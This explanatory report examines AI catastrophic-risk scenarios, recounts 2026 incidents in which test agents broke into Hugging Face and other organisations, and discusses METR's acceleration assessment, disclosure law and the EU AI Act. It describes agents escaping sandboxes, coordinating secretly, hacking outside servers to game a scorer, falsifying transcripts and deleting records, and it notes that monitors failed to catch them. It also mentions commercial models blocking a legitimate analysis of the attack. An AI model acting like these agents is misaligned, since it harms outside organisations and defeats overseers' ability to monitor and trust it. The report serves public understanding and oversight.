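Parts of this scenario are already real. Claude now leads some of Anthropic's model research, and experimenters have caught models scheming clumsily in controlled tests. But the scenario also requires a system to deceive competent staff for a long time while pursuing its own goal, and the case for that still rests on arguments about future systems.

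### A few people with too much power

An AI system that obeys its users could still cause a catastrophe. Stix and colleagues imagine an executive and a few trusted researchers who have sole access to their company's newest model. They use it to improve its own software. This requires no new data centre, so outsiders might not notice. The company can then run a vast AI workforce around the clock, and it outcompetes firms that rely on people. Governments come to depend on its systems for work as important as military command. Finally, the group uses the model's skill at persuasion and hacking to control a government or overthrow it.

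Coups have traditionally needed many conspirators, any of whom might refuse to take part or reveal the plot. AI workers trained to obey would remove that protection. The last step of the scenario is the least convincing, because soldiers and police officers would still have to follow the new rulers' orders or be replaced by machines. The scenario also assumes that nobody in the company leaks the secret.

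### Less time to find faults

Automating AI research could make either scenario harder to stop. Stix and colleagues illustrate this with algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation a model needs in training to reach a given performance. They take an estimate that efficiency triples every year and suppose that automation raises this to a ninefold gain per year. A ninefold gain is two triplings, so a tripling would take six months instead of a year.

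This only doubles the speed of progress, although they call it tripling the rate. At three times the speed, efficiency would improve 27-fold in a year, and a normal year's progress would take four months.

Suppose a company builds a new model every twelve months and needs four months to test it properly. It has eight months to correct any faults before the next model arrives. If it builds models twice as fast, it has two months, and at triple speed it has none. By then, a faulty model may also have helped to train its successor and may have passed the fault on.

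The numbers are invented, and AI could also speed up testing. The company could wait for the tests to finish, though competition gives it a reason not to.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the activity that followed came from a research model built only for internal use. GPT-5.6 Sol, now publicly available, accounted for less of it.

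OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a file, although the agents were supposed to work separately. Two weeks later, an agent got onto the internet without permission. One of OpenAI's teams noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. The agents then overloaded an internal service, which OpenAI's security team rebuilt in early July. The rebuild happened to erase the agents' message board, but the people leading the response didn't know how the agents had been using it.

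The tests resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, gives the results of its inquiry with Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending over 70,000 messages and files. They began running commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

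Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible as set. They had already found a way to get the answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows they expected the automated scorer to check how they got their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check how they got their answers, so they gained nothing from the attack.

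Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken in, but it did not yet know whose system it was. The next day, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July, an internal alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents, which had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters that day. OpenAI connected the agents to the break-in on 20 July, nine days after they first ran commands at Hugging Face, and publicly admitted the connection on 21 July.

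Axios reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they also reached five customer datasets that seemed related to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public, and no unauthorised software change reached its users. Inside OpenAI, the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including login details for a security tool, but the company found no effect on its customers' data or its products. The damage was serious for both companies, but none of it was physical.

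The public knows most of this because the companies chose to disclose it. OpenAI (2026) described the main model as "pre-release" in its first account, on 21 July. A week later it explained that it had never meant to release the model, so a safety test due at release, the kind Toner criticised, would never have covered it. OpenAI also reported that the agents had used accounts on four other services. The full technical report followed on 26 August.

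OpenAI also let three outside investigators work at its offices for six days and gave them about 1,300 transcripts of what agents had done. But it limited the dates they could study, and it could remove non-public information from their findings. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth an estimated $400,000. Forlini noted that OpenAI still had not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. Alabama's attorney general had sent the company a subpoena that week.

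### Anthropic's incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had also entered real organisations' systems during hacking tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected them.

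In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name similar to its fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After further study, it concluded that the models had explained away strong evidence to the contrary and recklessly pursued their tasks. It still judged the incidents narrow in scope. In each run, a single copy of a model worked on its assigned exercise, without coordinating with others or hiding what it did.

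The faulty setup cannot explain every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it again took unauthorised actions.

### From a break-in to a catastrophe

The July incident supports some of what Stix and colleagues had only conjectured. OpenAI had not applied its usual customer safeguards to the test. When it later ran similar tests with ChatGPT's normal instructions and controls, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI was also not running its best monitoring system on the test. It estimates that the system's current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for breaking the rules,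 as in the loss-of-control scenario.

The agents also tampered with the records people would use to investigate them. METR found small-scale falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, but a more capable group of agents might use similar methods against its human overseers.

This was still far from a catastrophe. OpenAI had told the agents to attack software, an unusual task for an AI researcher. As far as anyone has found, the agents made their plans to pass a test, not to gain lasting power. Some agents refused to take part. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the tests and locked the main model away.

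The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged that systems at the time lacked the abilities for this, but their evidence ended before December 2025. OpenAI called the July incident a "warning shot" and said that loss-of-control incidents were now possible. The agents had escaped OpenAI's control for days, but this was not the lasting loss of control that Bengio and colleagues meant.

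A few such incidents also aren't enough to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, because that depends on how often a small failure grows into a large one, and there are no examples of that to count. The incidents might even lower the risk by leading companies to improve their security. OpenAI paused some training and delayed its largest planned run, at what it said was significant cost. But if future models are better at hiding, companies may not get a warning as obvious as this one.

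### Dangers from released models

Criminals can misuse AI models by subscribing to them, without any model escaping from a laboratory. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, 2025). Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to misuse Claude that the company disrupted over the following months, including hacking, surveillance and biological misuse, but it could not include any attempts the company failed to detect.

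These cases seriously challenge the idea that danger lies mainly inside the companies. The July agents were trying to pass a test, but a hostile government might deliberately use similar agents to attack a power grid. Bengio and colleagues found that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI in attacks. In one competition, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can also use such an agent to repair flaws, and the experts could not say whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

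Biological weapons could kill far more people than most cyberattacks. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. That is weaker evidence of danger than a test showing that the models can provide this help. A novice with good instructions still needs materials and laboratory skill, and Inside Privacy notes in its summary of the review that these barriers leave the real increase in risk very uncertain. But if the barriers failed even once, an infectious pathogen could spread without further help from AI.

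Some of the relevant tools are much less familiar than chatbots. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the review, notes that 23% of the best biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, and that 61.5% of those are fully open-source. By these figures, about one in seven of the best tools fits both descriptions. Only 3% of the 375 tools surveyed had any safeguards.

A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers, but not one whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download. Users can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards more easily and run it without monitoring. OpenAI expects open models to match the abilities behind the July incident soon. A danger confined to a frontier developer this year may therefore exist on thousands of private computers later, though defenders will have had some time to prepare.

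Open models can help those defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the material looked like an attack. Its staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

If most catastrophic risk came from released models, the third premise would be wrong about products, since public chatbots are highly visible. It would be closer to the truth about uses, because people caught in an epidemic or a blackout would probably not know that a chatbot had helped cause it. A patient who refuses an AI diagnosis does nothing to stop a terrorist from misusing the same model, but safety tests before release could help prevent such misuse.

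### When many agents fail together

Ordinary firms could also create catastrophic risk if they all relied on the same few models. Suppose that five power companies use AI agents, and each has a 1% chance of a serious agent failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is one in ten billion. If the companies all use one model and any serious failure hits all five at once, the chance is one in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so a record of past failures at single companies might not reveal the difference.

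The evidence for this danger is indirect. Bengio and colleagues found that current methods cannot make AI reliable enough for many high-stakes settings, and that agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm. The July incident showed that agents can spread bad behaviour to one another. In one exchange published by OpenAI, an agent reasoned that it should not harm a real outside service and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead.

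But those agents shared a message board and were working on the same kind of test without the usual safeguards. Agents at separate power companies would normally have different tasks and no way to contact each other. They could still fail together if an attacker found a flaw in the model they all used, or if its developer sent all of them a bad update.

### Comparing the risks

Bengio and colleagues group risks by cause, not by whether the public can see them. Malicious use, which includes cyberattacks and biological weapons, comes from people who obtain AI systems. Malfunctions include unreliable agents and loss of control, which could begin inside a developer or at one of its customers. Systemic risks come from widespread use and include job losses and weaker human judgement. Some involve very visible products, such as companion apps, which have tens of millions of users. Their review has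 no separate heading for a small group seizing power with an internal model.

It also does not rank these risks by where they begin, so it cannot show whether *most* catastrophic risk lies in low-visibility uses. The case is stronger for the more modest claim that the uses people most readily refuse are not the ones most likely to lead to catastrophe, and weaker for the claim that internal deployment is more dangerous than the misuse of released models.

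In the table, the "harm so far" entries rest on evidence and the "worst case" entries on argument. The visibility entries are rough judgements.

| Use | Type of risk | Harm so far (evidence) | Worst case (argument) | Do outsiders notice the AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research automation at a frontier developer | Loss of control | No catastrophe | Lasting loss of human control | Rarely |
| Internal model controlled by a few people | Seizure of power | No known case | Overthrow of a government | Rarely |
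| Internal tests of hacking ability | Break-ins at other organisations | Stolen data, deleted records | An attack that disables a bank or hospital | Usually only after disclosure |
| Released or open models used for hacking | Cyberattack | Real attacks, none catastrophic | Collapse of critical systems | They know the product, but rarely its part in an attack |
| Released or open models used in biology | Biological attack | Attempted misuse | Mass death | They may know the product, but rarely its misuse |
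| Agents in ordinary firms | Shared failure | Errors in individual tasks | Several critical services fail at once | Rarely |
| Driverless taxis | Crashes | Individual accidents | Many crashes at once after a hack or a bad update | Yes |
| Medical prediction software | Wrong decisions | Missed sepsis cases, false alarms | The same error in many hospitals | Sometimes |

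## What outsiders can see of AI use inside companies

Statistics offices and software makers publish figures on how many firms use AI. Frontier developers mostly choose what to publish about their own research, but in 2026 one let outsiders study how much AI was speeding up its research.

### How many firms use AI?

Adoption figures differ largely because surveys measure different things. In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the US Census Bureau asks firms of all sizes about the previous two weeks. Until late 2025 it asked whether they had used AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% said yes. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and the share rose to more than 15%. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, surveys only businesses with at least ten employees. It found that 20% of them used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier.

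Worker surveys count people, so a large employer has more weight than a small one. They can also detect staff who use a chatbot without telling their manager. The Rutgers survey, which covered whether people's jobs required AI, is a worker survey.

These methods could all be accurate and still give different figures. Consider a hypothetical region with 900 firms of five people and 100 firms of 200 people, where 10% of the small firms and 60% of the large ones use AI. At the firms that use AI, half the staff use it. A survey of all firms would find 15% using AI, a survey of firms with ten or more employees would find 60%, and a survey of workers would find about 25%.

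Developers can see how people use their products, but not how the rest of the economy works. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, an average of fewer than two sessions each. Since users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, the sample can cover only a small part of their work. It also consists of interactive sessions, so it is little help in studying agents that run overnight unattended.

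None of these sources measures what agents are allowed to do or how often they go wrong. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write adverts and a bank whose agent can move customers' money would both answer yes when the Census Bureau asks whether they use AI. The risk that several firms fail together depends on which systems their agents can change, who approves the changes, and whether the firms rely on the same model. Firms could find most of this information in their own records, but a survey limited to whether they use AI will not collect it.

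### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Frontier developers publish more about their internal use of AI than most firms do, but outsiders have had little way to check their claims. In 2026 Anthropic said that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. Tom's Hardware pointed out that nobody had audited the figures, which came out days after the company filed to go public. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

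The best outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

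METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times the old rate or as high as 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, meaning ones that a computer can mark. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that there was some disagreement within METR's team.

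The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests into one number. METR found that the score had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

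METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, the simplest interpretation is that it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, but it thought other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

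Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say only what kinds of evidence were missing, such as estimates of progress in algorithms and details of what might hold the company back. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic had planned a check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but dropped it midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

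### One graph, several readings

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that coding agents caused the acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the writer argues that progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed that year, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. The two companies may have had the same one-off speed-up at different times.

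Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, also found that an earlier acceleration coincided with reasoning models. It appeared in three of the group's four measures, but not in a set of unusual programming problems that models get five attempts to solve without outside tools. Companies had not been training their models for that kind of task, so a rising score may partly reflect which tasks companies choose to train for.

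Another possibility is that Anthropic made one large jump when it introduced its Mythos models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it fits a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. That rate would still be a substantial acceleration and falls inside METR's confidence interval.

This question is harder to answer with public information alone. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) observes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that there was a jump at Mythos and no other change. Mowshowitz thinks the internal models make that argument untenable. Including them raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

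Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, draws the most alarming conclusion. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the evidence that Anthropic removed. The argument is that AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two, for three reasons:

1. Better models come from more training computation and from better methods. If each normally contributes half of the progress, and only methods speed up, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of about two to three.
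2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and computing power matter equally, tripling the output with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra's range of two to three therefore becomes four to nine.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more work. This brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten.

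Cotra calls the result very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Those reports are weak support, because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered it very unlikely that AI was making Anthropic's staff work as if they were four times as fast. Cotra's calculation also assumes that AI assistance produced most of the doubling, so it starts from the wrong number if nostalgebraist is right about the cause.

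Progress on tests may not extend to the parts of research that are hard to grade. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If choosing what to study is the hard part, Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast on tests without bringing the company much closer to automating its researchers.

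CSET predicted in January 2026 that new evidence might not resolve the disagreement, because the experts start with different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who expects each improvement to be harder than the last can accept METR's figure and still expect progress to level off. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence for a runaway acceleration afterward.

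### The public report and the private one

METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in its August 2026 risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

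Anthropic's public report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version that Anthropic gave METR. The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. From numbers in that version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

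Anthropic's public statement may have been true, since 1.97 is less than two and the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. Anthropic had also publicly admitted that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its models did so well on its most concrete tests that the tests no longer captured further improvement (Benzinga, 2026). But someone who read only the public version would have had little idea how close the company was to its own limit.

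This was the second time that year METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk while criticising its evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found the report's case inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that was too small, and it had counted one missing answer as a "no". Other evidence, including METR's own tests, was the main reason METR accepted that the risk was very low.

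### What the law requires companies to reveal

Anthropic invited METR in, but another developer could decline to invite anyone. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines whether laws in the European Union and the United States would let outsiders see internal deployment without an invitation, and finds three gaps in them.

It is often unclear whether the laws cover internal use. Many treat research and deployment as separate stages, but a company that uses an AI agent to improve its next model is doing both at once.

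The rules also suit products that change only when a new version comes out. A company might assess an internal model in January, then train it further and give it new tools every day in February. By March the model could be very different, but the rules wouldn't require the company to disclose anything if it considered each change too small to matter.

Regulators also lack information. Customers, journalists and rivals notice a released product but not an internal one. Regulators may need to know how capable a system is to show that the law covers it, but they may have no power to demand that information until they have shown this. This is less of a problem with today's leading developers, because they are already well known. It is harder to find out which unreleased models they have and what those models do.

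Kwon and Casper compared four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026. AIREA, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is a federal bill introduced in September 2025.

| Rules | How they treat internal use | What the government would learn | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably covered when a company puts a system into service for its own use | A general description of safety procedures, and serious incidents | Detailed test results for a model that stays inside the company |
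| California's SB 53 | Covered, but "extensive" use has no definition | Confidential risk summaries every quarter, and incidents within 15 days | The test data behind the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as in California, for models with a link to New York | The same summaries, incidents within 72 hours, and a register of developers | The test data, and warnings from staff, whom the Act does not protect |
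| AIREA | Developers must cooperate, but enforcement depends on release outside the company | Code, training data and model weights, on request | Internal models it has not heard of |

Not all of these rules were in force by December 2026. SB 53 took effect at the start of the year, and the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models in August. New York's law was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

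The state laws require more than Toner's complaint about release dates might suggest. A large developer has to describe how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model will evade oversight. California also protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger. But companies write the quarterly summaries themselves, and neither state has an independent way to verify them. An official who read only a summary might have to rely on the company's account, much like a member of the public who read Anthropic's August report.

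### Disclosure and its costs

In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The group wanted to give Washington a closer look at this work while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

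The main objection to disclosure is that it can help competitors. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's assessment were meant to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If a company revealed that AI had sped up one stage of training, its rivals would know where to use their own agents. Some of them might supervise those agents less carefully, so the disclosure could increase the danger it was meant to reveal.

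This argument is stronger for methods than for results. A company can report how much of its research AI leads, or how often an agent has evaded its controls, without explaining how it trains its models. Even a result alone might encourage rivals, but they had already learned from METR's headline estimate that AI could probably double the pace. Secrecy also protects a company from embarrassment, and outsiders cannot tell which purpose a redaction serves. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's conclusions depended on that evidence.

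Outside review also creates a security risk, because each reviewer who holds a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed the group's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A government agency with files from every frontier developer would be a more attractive target.

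### Regulators or the public?

Confidential inspection of the kind Toner proposed would avoid some of these drawbacks. Kwon and Casper point to American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. An inspector at a frontier developer could compare its private risk report with the public one, as METR did, without showing the private one to competitors. Chan and Huamani report that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have supported placing independent evaluators inside AI companies.

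Inspectors would be more independent if they had a legal right of access to companies. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work. Government inspectors can also be tempted by jobs in the industry they inspect, but a company could not refuse to let them back in because they had criticised it.

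A well-informed regulator could therefore do much of what public visibility would do, provided it also had the power to stop a dangerous project. But voters have to want such a regulator first. For that, they would probably need to know that AI is speeding up the work and that the evidence is mostly secret, but they do not need to know how Anthropic trains its models. METR has made both facts public. Mowshowitz wants Congress to demand the full assessment, which would let elected politicians see the evidence without necessarily publishing it.

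Secret evidence also gets less criticism. Within days of METR's report, outsiders had redrawn its graph and proposed causes other than AI assistance. They could do this because Anthropic had allowed METR to publish the test scores. Nobody outside the two organisations could do the same with the evidence METR found most informative. A regulator that kept everything confidential would have to find its own mistakes without outside help.

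## How the EU AI Act chose its risk categories

Job applicants can rarely refuse to be screened by hiring software, but they can elect politicians who regulate it. The mismatch claim's second premise is that distrust of a use slows that use. The European Union's AI Act is a good place to look for this effect because it puts strict duties on software that screens job and loan applications, two of the least popular uses in American polls. The Act supports the premise only if distrust influenced lawmakers' choice of these categories and the rules have slowed those uses.

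### How the Act sorts AI

The Act ranks most AI systems by what people use them for. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, lists nine banned practices in its online guide *AI Act*, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and indiscriminately collecting images of faces from the internet to build facial recognition databases.

High-risk systems rank below the banned uses, and companies may sell them if they meet requirements such as those on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product, such as a medical device, for which EU law already requires an outside check. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, policing,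 migration, and courts and elections.

A provider can decide that its product in one of these areas poses no significant risk, as long as it documents its reasons and registers the product. A program that only converts CVs into a standard format might qualify, but one that ranks the applicants would not.

The Act's transparency rules also require companies to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot, and to mark AI-generated images so that software can detect them. Most remaining uses face almost no new rules.

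The Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, in a separate chapter. Their developers must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion calculations a second, would take about 12 days to do that many. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

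Like the threshold in California's SB 1047, this one can miss capable models that took less computation to train. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, using annex criteria listed by EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency. Some of those criteria concern how many customers a model has, so they are little help in assessing a model with no customers.

Legislators gave examples of systemic risk in the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. The examples include help with making biological weapons, loss of control over a model, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The drafters therefore did consider catastrophic risk, though someone could still argue that the Act deals with it badly.

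### A law meant to speed AI up

In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper with its first plans for the law. The Commission named lack of trust as a main reason Europe was slow to adopt AI. It expected clear rules to build trust among consumers and businesses, who would then adopt AI faster. It also wanted hospitals, utilities and transport services to start using AI quickly.

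If the Commission was right, distrust was slowing AI before any law existed, which supports the second premise. But a law that reduced this distrust would speed up adoption. A voter who wanted AI kept out of hiring altogether might get a law that made employers more comfortable using it.

The Commission proposed a two-part test for high-risk AI. The system had to operate in a sector where serious risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport or energy, and the particular use also had to be risky. A flaw in a hospital's appointment system, for example, would not normally justify new rules. One sign of a risky use was that people could not reasonably avoid its effects. The test therefore gives most weight to uses that people have no chance to refuse, which is nearly the opposite of basing regulation on what customers reject.

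The Commission made two exceptions to its test. AI for recruitment and AI that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, would count as high-risk in every sector.

A public consultation on the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) ran from February to June that year. Wahl reports in *Commission*, a summary for the law journal *eucrim*, that the consultation drew more than 1,250 contributions and that 90% of participants feared AI would violate fundamental rights. About 42% wanted new rules only for high-risk uses, while 31% were sceptical of that limit. These figures document public worry before the AI Act was proposed, but they are a poor guide to what Europeans in general thought, because the participants chose to take part and many people who respond to such consultations work for companies or campaign groups.

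The European Commission noted in its April 2021 proposal that the leaders of the member states had also called for high-risk uses to be clearly identified. They wanted the Commission to address bias and the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach their results as well.

The Commission also wanted to stop each country from writing its own rules. A German advisory body had already suggested five levels of regulation, up to a complete ban, and Malta had a voluntary certificate. The first recital of the proposal, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, describes the law's purpose as improving the internal market and preventing member states from restricting AI on their own. The law could therefore make it harder for one country to ban AI from loan decisions, even if its voters wanted to.

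### Scandals and stated reasons

Several entries on the high-risk list resemble well-known scandals. The resemblance is easy to see and the influence is much harder to establish.

In 2018, Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool because it marked down women's CVs. The Commission's white paper put recruitment on the list two years later, but it cited the importance of work to individuals and the EU's existing law on equality in employment. In Recital 57 of the Act, legislators referred to people's career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers. In later guidance, the Commission warns that hiring systems may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination. Amazon's tool illustrates that danger, but officials could have reached the same conclusion from the EU's directive against discrimination at work alone, which dates from 2000.

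The link between the Act's benefits category and the Dutch childcare scandal is similar. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring program that counted foreign nationality against them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, three months before the Commission proposed the Act. But the white paper had already mentioned social security as a possible high-risk area in February 2020. The scandal was in the Dutch news by then, so it may have had some influence. Legislators justified the category in Recital 58 by saying that people who need benefits depend on the authorities and are in a weak position to challenge them.

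The origins of the facial recognition category are better documented. The white paper cites a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that facial analysis programs rarely misjudged the gender of lighter-skinned men but often misjudged that of darker-skinned women. It also cites research from Catalonia showing that software for predicting whether young offenders will reoffend gave different results for men and women, and for Spaniards and foreigners. So the Commission certainly knew about research on bias. But Buolamwini and Gebru tested programs that guess a person's gender, while the Commission's category covered systems that pick a known individual out of a crowd, which people may object to even if the systems make no mistakes.

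The clearest case of public outcry becoming law came later, in 2026, when the EU added a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Legislators wrote that the spread of "nudification" apps had created an urgent need for the ban, so the influence doesn't have to be inferred from timing or resemblance.

### Older law as the source of the list

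The high-risk list might look much the same if nobody had distrusted AI. The European Commission's *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence* divides the new risks into risks to safety and security and risks to fundamental rights. EU law already covered both. Some AI systems are classed as high-risk through product-safety law, and most of Annex III concerns rights that Europeans had before AI, such as equal treatment at work and a fair trial.

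This explanation accounts for some entries that distrust does not. Annex III covers the safety components of electricity, gas and water supplies, and the Council of the EU (2021), where national governments negotiate laws, added digital infrastructure. These uses get little public attention, but their failure could do great damage. Driverless cars, by contrast, are among the uses people distrust most, yet separate vehicle laws govern most of what matters about them.

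Existing law doesn't fully explain the categories, though. It protects people in far more situations than Annex III covers, so legislators still had to decide which ones were urgent, and they may have thought first of cases they had read about. Earlier public anger also did much to shape anti-discrimination law. Still, the legal explanation fits more of the list and matches the reasons officials wrote down. Distrust of AI may have made the Act more likely to pass without much affecting its categories.

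### Do Europeans sort uses the same way?

*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the Act's categories with public opinion. The researchers surveyed 488 Germans in June 2025 about using AI for two legal tasks, consultation and mediation. Each participant read a story about a landlord and a tenant who ask AI tools about their rights, fail to agree and go to court, where another AI tool proposes a settlement without a human judge. The researchers treat consultation as outside the Act's high-risk category and mediation as inside it.

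Participants then rated whether the benefits of each use outweighed its risks, on a scale from 1 (do not agree) to 5 (fully agree). The average was 3.29 for consultation and 3.28 for mediation. Chance alone could move either average by about 0.1 in a sample this size, so the survey gives no evidence that people saw the high-risk task as worse.

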